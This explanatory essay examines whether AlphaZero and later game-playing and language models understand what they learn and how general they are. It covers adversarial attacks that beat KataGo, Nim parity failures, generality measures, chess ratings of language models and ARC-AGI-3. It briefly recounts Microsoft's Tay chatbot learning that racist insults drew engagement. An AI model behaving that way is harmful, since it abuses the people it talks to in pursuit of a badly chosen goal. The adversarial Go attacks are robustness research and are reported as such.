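| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could attack it, then retreated it to a square it could have reached in the first place. The grandmaster had moved the bishop there directly. White lost no time by the detour, because Black spent a move pushing the pawn, and that push weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever". This player at first solved none of the four puzzles on this concept, and later solved two of four new ones.

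Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. This is encouraging but far from conclusive. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. There was no comparison group, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to the format. "Correct" also meant agreeing with AlphaZero, so players could score better by learning which moves the program tends to choose as well as by learning chess. On another concept, one player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

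Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an account of this work according to which the players' comments suggested some explicit understanding, but it is hard to judge how complete that understanding was. AlphaZero provided only moves and lines of play, and the grandmasters worked out what the moves were for. The study qualifies Strogatz's complaint that AlphaZero "can't share that understanding with us", since people can learn from it, but leaves open whether AlphaZero had any understanding to share.

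### A program trained to beat KataGo

If a superhuman program grasped why its moves were good, it should not collapse against a weak opponent with an odd plan. KataGo, the open-source Go program that improved on AlphaZero's method, does collapse this way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attacking program trained solely to defeat KataGo. The attacker wins by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo badly misjudges, not by playing Go well.

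A Go player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into building a group that closes into a ring, then slowly surrounds it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts can learn this trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help, so KataGo is "superhuman" only in the sense that it beats the best players in the world when they play normally.

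The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo's latest network playing without search. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, more than five times as many as AlphaZero used in training, the attacker still won 973 of 1,000 games.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training, which seemed to work at first. Against an updated network, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo played without search, and none of 400 when KataGo ran 600 simulations per move. But when the researchers trained the attacker further, it began beating the new network too. It used the same trick, with the ring now in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

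*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a later attack on KataGo. The developers had added more examples in February 2024, and the researchers trained another attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of its games even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. That is much lower than 97%, against a much deeper search, so the defences had made the attack harder. But KataGo had still not learned the general point that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group.

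### Nim and the parity problem

A program can lose to a trick and still be close to perfect in most positions. To measure how close, researchers need a game whose best moves they already know. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) uses Nim, in which two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

Nim has a simple rule for perfect play. The player writes each heap's size in binary, as a sum of eights, fours, twos and ones, and counts how many heaps use each of these numbers. A player who leaves every count even can always win. The opponent must change one heap, which makes at least one count odd, and the player can then make them all even again. On the empty board every count is zero, which is even, so only the player following the rule can take the last counter.

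Consider a position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The eights, twos and ones each appear an odd number of times. Only a change to the heap of nine can make all three counts even at once. That heap must lose its eight and its one and gain a two, which leaves a heap of two. The only winning move is therefore to take seven counters from the heap of nine.

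Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on five-heap Nim and gave it this position. Its network assigned a probability of 97.4% to taking eight counters, which loses, and below 0.2% to taking seven, which wins. After the program takes eight, the opponent can remove the heap of three, leaving two matching pairs (1 and 1, 5 and 5), and then copy every move. Searching did not help. The program's visit shares imply that it tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in the first four million. The first visit presumably also returned a poor value, since a good one would have made the search try the move again sooner.

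The same program played the opening position correctly. Zhou and Riis call a player a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the normal start of the game, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in any position that could arise. Their program was much closer to being a champion than an expert, and it got worse quickly as the number of heaps grew. With five heaps, the network classified positions as winning or losing with about 90% accuracy. With six heaps its accuracy was just over 60%, and with seven it was close to chance.

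The rule is hard for a neural network to learn because it depends on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. A network learns by building on partial clues, and parity offers almost none. If you cover part of a chess position, the rest is usually still a good guide to who is winning, but covering a small part of a Nim position can remove all the information, because one hidden counter may turn an even column odd.

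Two further experiments support this explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for every position, the program became about twice as accurate at choosing moves in five-heap Nim. They also changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. Parity no longer matters in this version, and the best plan is to take one counter at a time. The original type of network learned this plan within ten rounds of training.

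Zhou and Riis used a far smaller program than DeepMind's and ran only 50 to 100 simulations per move in training, compared with AlphaZero's 800. Their program also read the heaps in order, although the order makes no difference in Nim. They say they wanted to diagnose a difficulty, not to prove that no such program could master the game. A larger or better-designed program might master it.

They did find related weaknesses in Leela Chess Zero, which trained on a much larger scale. In one position from a game against Stockfish, Leela examined more than a million positions without finding a forced checkmate in five moves, which alpha-beta search would typically find almost at once. Kasparov had expected something like this in his 2018 *Science* editorial, *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, where he warned that even in chess an AI would sometimes "fail to detect exceptions to their rules".

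### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong and colleagues ran a similar test on two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to get four in a row. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left corner loses. The researchers had their AlphaZero-style program play 60 games against itself in each setting and checked the moves against an exact solver.

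They also trained a second version with the solver labelling some of the best moves. This version did not learn only from self-play, but it helps to show what was missing.

| Game | Best moves found, self-play only | Error-free games | Best moves found, with solver's labels | Error-free games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
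| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

In both versions of Chomp, the program trained only by self-play gave up a winning position on the first move of every game. In Connect Four, its first error usually came within the first two moves. The Connect Four solver gives higher scores to faster wins, so some of the moves counted as errors may have been slower wins, not real mistakes. But the game that Kong and colleagues examined in detail moved repeatedly between won, drawn and lost positions, which means many of the errors were real.

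On square Chomp boards, by contrast, the program found the right move whenever a win was available in the games examined. Square boards have a much simpler solution: the first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then mirrors each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. A board one column wider has no such symmetry. The program's success on square boards and failure on the wider ones suggest that it had found a pattern that happened to solve the easier case.

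The results with the solver's labels show that the network was capable of playing 10-by-11 Chomp without error from the start, but self-play had not taught it to do so. Even so, the improved program chose a best move in only 83% of randomly generated positions on that board, so it was still not an expert in Zhou and Riis's sense.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

AlphaZero learns from positions in its own games. As it improves, it stops playing moves it rates as bad, so the resulting positions become rare in its training data. Its estimates for them stay poor, but it rarely loses games because of this, since its opponent is a copy of itself that avoids and misjudges the same positions. The random noise that DeepMind added to the search reduces the problem but cannot cover every position in a game as large as Go.

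The Nim example shows how this happens. The five-heap game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the winning first move is to take the whole heap of nine. The trained program gave that move a probability of 97.9%. Once it had learned to open this way, it would rarely have met later positions with the heap of nine untouched. The position in the table above is one of them, and it can arise only if the first player mistakenly starts by taking counters from the heap of seven.

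A similar explanation fits KataGo. A competent opponent would rarely try to win by encircling a ring of stones, so self-play gave KataGo little practice at evaluating one. But an attacker trained against KataGo is rewarded for finding the positions that self-play neglected.

Kong and colleagues point out that errors can also reinforce themselves. If the network misjudges a type of position, the search that relies on it will favor poor moves there, and the network will then learn to imitate them. In most chess and Go positions, the search corrects the network often enough for play to improve. But in games like Nim, where the network's estimates may be no better than chance, the search gets little useful guidance and play stops improving.

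More varied training data would therefore help, but probably not enough in every case. KataGo still lost to new variants of the attack after its developers added examples of it to the training data. In Nim, the lookup table did better than the neural network with the same training procedure, which suggests that part of the problem is which patterns neural networks learn easily.

### Do people do any better?

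Grandmasters have blind spots too, and few people would conclude from this that they don't understand chess. In Schut and colleagues' study, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's move in 39 of the first 52 puzzles. The researchers suggest that this was partly because players learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, that stop them from considering some good moves.

The contest with KataGo was also unfair in that the attacker could practise as often as it liked against a fixed copy of the program, which never learned from its defeats. Nobody can practise this way against a human champion, and if they could, they might well find some bizarre weaknesses.

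The reply shows that a player can make mistakes, even predictable ones, and still understand the game, but it is less convincing about the kind of mistake KataGo made. The moves grandmasters missed were difficult for anyone, whereas KataGo lost large groups of stones to a plan that people can follow and carry out. When its developers corrected the problem in one part of the board, the same plan worked in another.

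A reasonable test of understanding, then, is whether a player can still find the right move when the position changes but the reason for the move still applies. Someone who learns the Nim rule with five heaps can play with fifty, although the arithmetic takes longer. The player doesn't have to explain the reason in words. Many strong players cannot explain their best moves, and a program could print the Nim rule without being able to use it.

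By this test, understanding is a matter of degree and varies from one idea to another. AlphaZero does fairly well on the chess concepts that Schut and colleagues studied, because the same internal pattern recurs across many positions and some of these patterns affect its moves. Strogatz was right to see more than brute calculation in its play. KataGo does badly on ring-shaped groups, and Zhou and Riis's program does badly on Nim with more than a few heaps. Nobody would have predicted those failures from the programs' strength or the elegance of their games, so a winning record is a poor guide to how much a program has understood.

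## What "general" means for an algorithm and for an agent

Playing a different game takes more than handling an unusual position in a familiar one. Whether AlphaZero was "general" depends on whether the word describes a method, a trained agent, or a learner. A method is general if engineers can rerun it on many tasks. A trained agent is general if the same agent can do many tasks. A learner is general if it can learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, with little practice and no help from its designers.

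AlphaZero was general only as a method. DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each. Marcus pointed out in 2018 that there was no evidence the system could use anything it had learned in one game to play another, as people can to some extent. AlphaZero also had to play each game millions of times to master it.

An agent can do many tasks and still be slow to learn them. In February 2018 DeepMind released IMPALA, a system that learned 57 Atari video games and 30 three-dimensional levels by trial and error. Quanta Magazine reported that IMPALA seemed to transfer knowledge between tasks, so that practice at one game also improved its play at others.

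### Changing the game

Marcus listed some requests that a human Go player could handle immediately but DeepMind's programs could not, such as playing on a board of another size or shape, losing territory on purpose, and saying whether the position is symmetrical. He suspected that a new board or goal might mean retraining from scratch. AlphaZero's design suggests that some of these changes would take much more work than others.

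AlphaZero's Go network has one output for each of the board's 361 points and one for passing, so it cannot produce every move on a larger board. A 21-by-21 board needs 442 outputs, 80 more than the network has. Chess is more awkward because the move encoding only covers moves of up to seven squares. A 10-by-10 board allows moves of nine squares and raises the number of encoded moves from 4,672 to 8,900. Engineers would have to build and train new output layers, but they could probably keep much of the rest of the network, since convolutional layers detect the same local patterns on a board of any size. KataGo's developers train one network on many board sizes from the start.

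AlphaZero might be able to play legally under a changed rule without retraining, because the rules are in separate software from the network. If chess abolished castling, an engineer could edit that software and the search would immediately exclude the move. But the network would still evaluate positions based on what it had learned from ordinary chess, and might overestimate a king's safety. A rule that let pawns step sideways would not require new outputs either, because the network's list of moves already includes a one-square sideways step from every square, whatever piece stands there. But the network would not have learned when a pawn should make that move.

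DeepMind has tried both of these changes. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) worked with Kramnik on nine chess variants that each changed the rules slightly. They trained a new player for each variant and found that the values of the pieces differed between variants, so a network trained on ordinary chess would have misjudged some exchanges.

How much retraining AlphaZero would need to lose on purpose depends on whether its opponent is trying to win or lose. If the opponent is trying to win, a small change to the search should be enough, so that AlphaZero picks moves with low values instead of high ones on its own turns. The network's estimates would still be useful, because a position it rates as lost usually is. If both players are trying to lose, the estimates are misleading, because the network learned them from games in which both sides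 tried to win. Someone would have to reverse the score, so that a loss counts as +1, and repeat the whole training run, which in chess means another 44 million games. Reversing the score is a trivial edit to the program, but almost nothing the network had learned would carry over.

Self-play alone would never teach AlphaZero to report whether a position is symmetrical, because the network has no output for the answer and would earn no reward for giving it. The network may well contain this information, as McGrath and colleagues found for many chess concepts using probes, but extracting it takes a different kind of training.

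Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, did this on a large scale. Their system, Queen, connects a network from Leela Chess Zero to a small language model. In the first stage, they left both unchanged and trained little more than the connection, using questions whose answers a program could generate and check. The questions first covered where the pieces were, then legal moves and captures, and finally the position after up to eight moves.

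The team then taught Queen to explain its moves, using a training loop inspired by AlphaZero's. Queen analysed the positions after its most promising moves and combined these analyses into an explanation of the original position. It then learned to produce such explanations directly. Over seven rounds, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same online scale.

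Queen can answer questions that Leela cannot, but most of its chess ability comes from Leela. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) reports that the chess network is rated 2987. Without that network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

In all these cases, people have to rewrite the rules, add the outputs or reverse the score before the algorithm can start learning again. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that he saw a huge gulf between AI and the creative exploration of ideas, which he said was "mostly going on in the minds of the great AI researchers". A human player who hears about a new rule can work out some of its consequences without help.

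### Legg and Hutter's measure

One way to measure generality is to score an agent on many tasks, but then someone has to choose the tasks. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter avoided the choice in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by including every task a computer could pose. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The score of an agent *A* is

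Υ(*A*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(*A*, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate. *V*(*A*, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, so an agent that earned half the possible reward there and none elsewhere would score about 0.0005. Chess needs a far longer program because it has to contain the rules and an opponent. Even if 1,000 bits were enough, which is unlikely, a perfect chess player would add less than 10^(−300) to its score by playing chess.

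By this measure, being superhuman at chess adds almost nothing to the trained player's score, and in other environments the player would earn rewards only by chance. The AlphaZero algorithm, including its training, can't run in most of the environments because it needs the rules before it can play its first training game. Legg and Hutter give the agent no description of its environment, so it has to work out the rules from what it observes, and the rewards it misses while learning lower its score.

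Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program. Other researchers have therefore looked for practical substitutes. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compares proposed tests of general intelligence, including one by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe that measures how well agents adapt to automatically generated environments. This test can accommodate agents that work at very different speeds.

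A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which chess is a single short instruction, and a chess program would then score much higher. Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this makes the measure entirely subjective. The measure is still a useful picture of complete generality, and three board games are a tiny sample by that standard. But it also ignores how an agent acquired its abilities. If programmers had stored solutions to a million environments in an agent, it would score as well in them as an agent that had worked out the same solutions itself.

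### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a definition that took this into account. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, he averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder when the test differs more from what the system has already encountered. Chollet argues that designers can achieve almost any level of skill at one task by programming in prior knowledge before the system starts, or by giving it unlimited experience through practice. Skill achieved this way is weak evidence that the system could deal with anything else.

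AlphaZero fits this description well because it played far more games in training than a person could in a lifetime. The comparison is a little unfair, since AlphaZero also became far stronger than any person. But DeepMind tested it on the same game it had practised, so it had little need to generalise beyond new positions.

However, AlphaZero's training games may not count as experience. They all took place inside DeepMind's computers, much like a person thinking a problem through before acting. If only encounters with the outside world count, AlphaZero had no experience before its matches against Stockfish. Chollet could answer that the exact simulator that made the practice possible was itself a great deal of prior knowledge. That is a good answer, but it makes the result depend on how we weigh a simulator against games played. Chollet's full formula does this with program lengths, so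 the difficulty of computing them applies here too.

Comparisons with people raise the same problem, since an adult who learns chess in an afternoon brings years of experience with objects, rules and opponents. Efficiency also isn't always important. If practice games are easy to generate, someone who wants a good chess move has no reason to care how many the system played. Efficiency matters much more for predicting how a system will handle a task nobody has prepared it for, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether AlphaZero was a step towards general AI.

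Disputes about current systems often depend on which sense of "general" people mean. In September 2026, Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treated generality and skill level as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that AGI arrived with language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. The AI researcher Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from much less reading. Agüera y Arcas means an agent that can do many tasks and Bach means one that learns efficiently, so both could be right about the same model.

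### Language models at chess

AlphaZero was highly skilled at a narrow range of tasks. Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, and can then attempt almost any task that people can put into words, though they have often not been very good at chess.

One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had helped solve long-standing open problems. The AGI Society relays OpenAI's account that a stronger internal model proposed a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra then formalised and checked it. But Astra plays chess only about as well as a good club player.

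That estimate comes from chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating, estimated from real results using Glicko-2*, a public ranking that includes models released in November 2026. The models play each other and several engines whose ratings on Lichess, a popular chess website, are already known. Each model receives the current position and the previous moves as text. The table lists each model at its highest-rated setting.

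| Model | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |
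| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 523 | 414–631 | 47 |

Most of these ratings are based on few games, so the order at the top could easily change, but the unexpected gaps lower down are too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 did little better than a program that picks moves at random, which has a fixed rating of 400. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, did far better than GPT-5.5 and about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. The changes that made newer models better at most things did not reliably make them better at chess.

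Even the best models sometimes attempt illegal moves, which AlphaZero cannot do. Claude Fable 5.2's first attempt was legal 98.2% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will attempt at least one illegal move in about half of its 40-move games. The ranking allows one retry, and a second illegal move loses the game. In its notes on method, chessbenchllm also predicts that the models would do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

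Language models are also well behind engines in other measurements, though the exact ratings differ. Bhaskar and colleagues put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, close to its rating in the table, but GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, nearly 500 points above its rating there. They used ratings for faster games, and results also depend on how researchers present the position and how long the model may reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro would be expected to score roughly one point in 90 games against the Leela network inside Queen, based on the Elo formula and the network's reported rating of 2987. Stockfish is stronger still, with a rating above 3700 according to a Chessdom headline, although that rating is on a scale for engines and isn't directly comparable.

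The gap used to be wider. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena, where AI models compete at games. Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes a launch announcement as saying that language models were doing "not very well atm". OpenAI's o3 won the first chess exhibition, and Grok 4 came second. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that Kaggle estimated their human-equivalent ratings at 1686 and 1395. An engine needs a rating of about 3000 to enter the Top Chess Engine Championship.

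Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Game Arena's chess leaderboard by February 2026, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026). Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, writes that language models rely on pattern recognition, as people do, rather than calculating millions of positions. The models' written reasoning refers to familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. DeepMind had by then added poker and the social deduction game Werewolf to the arena, because chess cannot test how models deal with hidden information.

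Two tests from that period give a sense of how well language models played chess. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, an engine trained to play like a human amateur. Chessbenchllm now rates several newer models well above Maia-1100. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 positions, each with a single best move. The positions are newly generated, so a model can't have seen the answers. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, the best frontier model solved fewer than 40%. Five human players, most of them experienced, scored between 40% and 75% on samples of about 20 puzzles.

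All this concerns models playing without outside help. A language model with access to a computer could run Stockfish or write its own engine, and would then play as well as the engine. Whether that counts as the model's own skill depends on the purpose of the test. The ratings do show that a system can be good enough at mathematics to contribute to research and still lose to a program that can only play chess.

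### Learning unfamiliar games

A chess rating measures how well a model plays, however much chess it saw in training. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, instead uses games the player has never seen. It is the third in a series that began with Chollet's work, and its designers define AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Each game is a small, abstract, turn-based world with no instructions. The player has to experiment to discover what the actions do, infer the goal and then plan how to reach it. The games require only basic knowledge that people share, and human testers have solved every one. AlphaZero could not begin to play without being told the rules and the goal.

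ARC-AGI-3 measures speed of learning as well as success. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. A program that stumbles on the solution after thousands of attempts therefore scores badly. Most people don't match the baseline on every level either. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

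Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at every level of reasoning effort.

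| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize defends its standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the higher score seems a fairer measure of how quickly Astra can learn a new game, because human testers could remember what they had just been thinking, and preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games. OpenAI had already found the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company switched on similar settings.

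With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI. Astra was much less efficient with money. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra had also been trained on an enormous amount of text before its first ARC game, which would count as prior knowledge under Chollet's formula. Using few actions in a new game is therefore only part of what he meant by efficient learning.

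Scores have since reached 100%, which ARC Prize's results for November 2026 list for GPT-6.2, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. But not all language models have this ability yet. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first ARC test but only 5.81% on this one.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. For each game, Astra built its own tools, including models of the game's state, search algorithms and planners. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it started with a route-finding program, added the rules of combat, then modelled the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. After seeing the game, Astra wrote its own simulator and search, which DeepMind's engineers had to supply for AlphaZero. The human testers had no such tools, so their results aren't comparable with Astra's in this harness.

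ARC Prize's earlier study, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, argued that the games combine novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real-world tasks also demand. But in the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite goal, as in chess. ARC Prize cites these limits as reasons not to treat Astra's score as proof of AGI.

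## Why board games suit self-play, and what happened elsewhere

Chess, shogi and Go share several features that AlphaZero's training depends on. Many of the tasks people hoped to apply it to next, such as controlling robots or finding drugs, lack some of these features. Since 2017 researchers have tried the method, or parts of it, on games and practical problems that lack one or more of them. They had to change something each time, and some features proved much easier to do without than others.

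### What each step depends on

| Property of the game | Where AlphaZero uses it |
|---|---|
| Perfect information | The search starts from the position on the board. If part of the position were hidden, the search would not know where to start. |
| Fixed rules | The network learns from past games, so those games must be a reliable guide to future ones. |
| Exact simulator | Each simulation computes the position that follows from a move, often many moves deep. |
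| Unambiguous result | The result *z* is the target for the value estimate. |
| Finite list of moves | The policy has one output for every move, and the search counts its visits to each. |
| Cheap repetition | One result says little about any one position, so the network needs millions of games. |
| Equally strong opponent | Wins and losses both occur, so results help to distinguish good positions from bad ones. |

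Self-play provides the last property automatically. A beginner program that played only against a champion would lose every game, so *z* would always be −1 and the network would learn to predict defeat from every position. A program playing a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, however strong it becomes. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that whenever a program discovers something in self-play, "your opponent immediately uses it against you".

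Board games also suit an untrained program because even random play ends in a result. In some video games, the player has to take a long series of correct actions before scoring any points. A program that starts with random actions may never get that far, and then it has no success to learn from.

### The doubts of 2018

Several researchers told Quanta Magazine in early 2018 that these properties were unusual. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called games "a very, very unusual thing" and was not sure that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily. He was particularly concerned about choosing the right goal. A chess program only has to maximise its score, but a self-driving car has to deliver its passenger, obey the law and give proper weight to human life in dangerous, uncertain situations. A badly chosen goal can be worse than none, and Domingos gave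 the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot designed to engage people on Twitter, which by his account learned that racist insults worked best.

Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, thought most AI researchers had neglected hidden information, which is part of most real-life strategic situations. Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms at Berkeley, pointed out that all the successes came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Simulations of a robot arm get the basic physics right but miss the details of touching a surface, so a robot has to practise screwing on a bottle cap with a real bottle. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, warned that a model a program has to estimate from experience is far worse than a perfect one, especially in a complex environment.

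Ivan Bratko, a computer scientist at the University of Ljubljana, focused on the supply of data in *AlphaZero – What's Missing?* (2018). He estimated from the preprint's charts that AlphaZero reached the level of the best human chess players after about 6.9 million games. ChessBase's main database, which covers the recorded history of human chess, contained 7.1 million games at the time. Bratko conceded that the match may be a coincidence and that the best players do not learn from all 7.1 million. The comparison still gives an idea of how many examples the method uses, and AlphaZero generated its 6.9 million games in about an hour and a half.

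Such quantities are out of reach when each example requires a physical experiment. Bratko had worked on a tracked robot that no simulator modeled accurately enough, so the team had to train it on the real machine, which took time and wore out the parts. Medical researchers can't increase the number of patients with a rare disease. Bratko argued that learning programs in such fields need to make up for scarce data with existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics, which is nearly the opposite of starting from a blank slate.

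He also objected that AlphaZero could not explain what it had learned. He judged it by three criteria from Donald Michie, an early AI researcher. A learning program meets the weakest if it improves with experience, the next if it can also state what it has learned in explicit symbols, and the strongest if people can use that statement to do the task better themselves. AlphaZero met only the weakest. The lack of an explanation hardly matters to someone who just wants to win at chess, because the result shows whether the moves were good, but it matters more to a doctor who can't test a treatment on a million simulated patients.

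### Poker and the value of a bluff

Brown's objection has lost most of its force, partly because of his own work. A very simple form of poker shows why hidden information is a problem for AlphaZero. The pot starts with two chips. Player A draws a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and looks at it without showing it to player B. A can then bet two more chips or stop. If A stops with a losing card, B takes the pot. If A bets, B can either fold, which gives A the pot, or match the bet, in which case the card determines who wins all the chips.

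A should always bet with a winning card. With a losing card, a bet is a bluff, and what it earns depends on how often A bluffs:

| A bluffs with a losing card | B's best reply | A's average gain per hand |
|---|---|---|
| never | always fold | 1 chip |
| half the time | folding and matching are equally good | 1.5 chips |
| always | always match | 1 chip |

The value of a bluff depends on what A would have done with other cards and on other occasions, because that determines what B should believe on seeing a bet. AlphaZero's search cannot take this into account. It gives each move a single value, and in a match it plays the move with the most visits. A player who does the same thing with every losing card ends up in the top or bottom row of the table.

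The best-known early poker programs used other methods. Libratus, which Brown built with his adviser Tuomas Sandholm, beat four professionals in January 2017, almost a year before AlphaZero. It finished $1.7 million ahead after 20 days of heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned partly by self-play but did not use neural networks.

In 2020 Brown and colleagues at Facebook brought poker programs closer to AlphaZero with ReBeL. It replaces the position with a set of probabilities, one for every hand each player might hold, given the bets so far. If the players know each other's strategies, both can work out these probabilities, so a search can start from them as it would from a board position that both players can see. In a game with perfect information, ReBeL reduces to something very like AlphaZero.

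This works for poker because Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible starting hands. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that such methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so they are practical only when little is hidden.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on one side of a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the other player's flag. Players can see where the opposing pieces stand but learn what a piece is only when it meets one of their own. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, far too many to give each one a probability. Gabriele Farina, who worked on the program that beat the best human player, says in Zewe (2026), *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, that techniques developed for poker "definitely could not scale in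 this setting".

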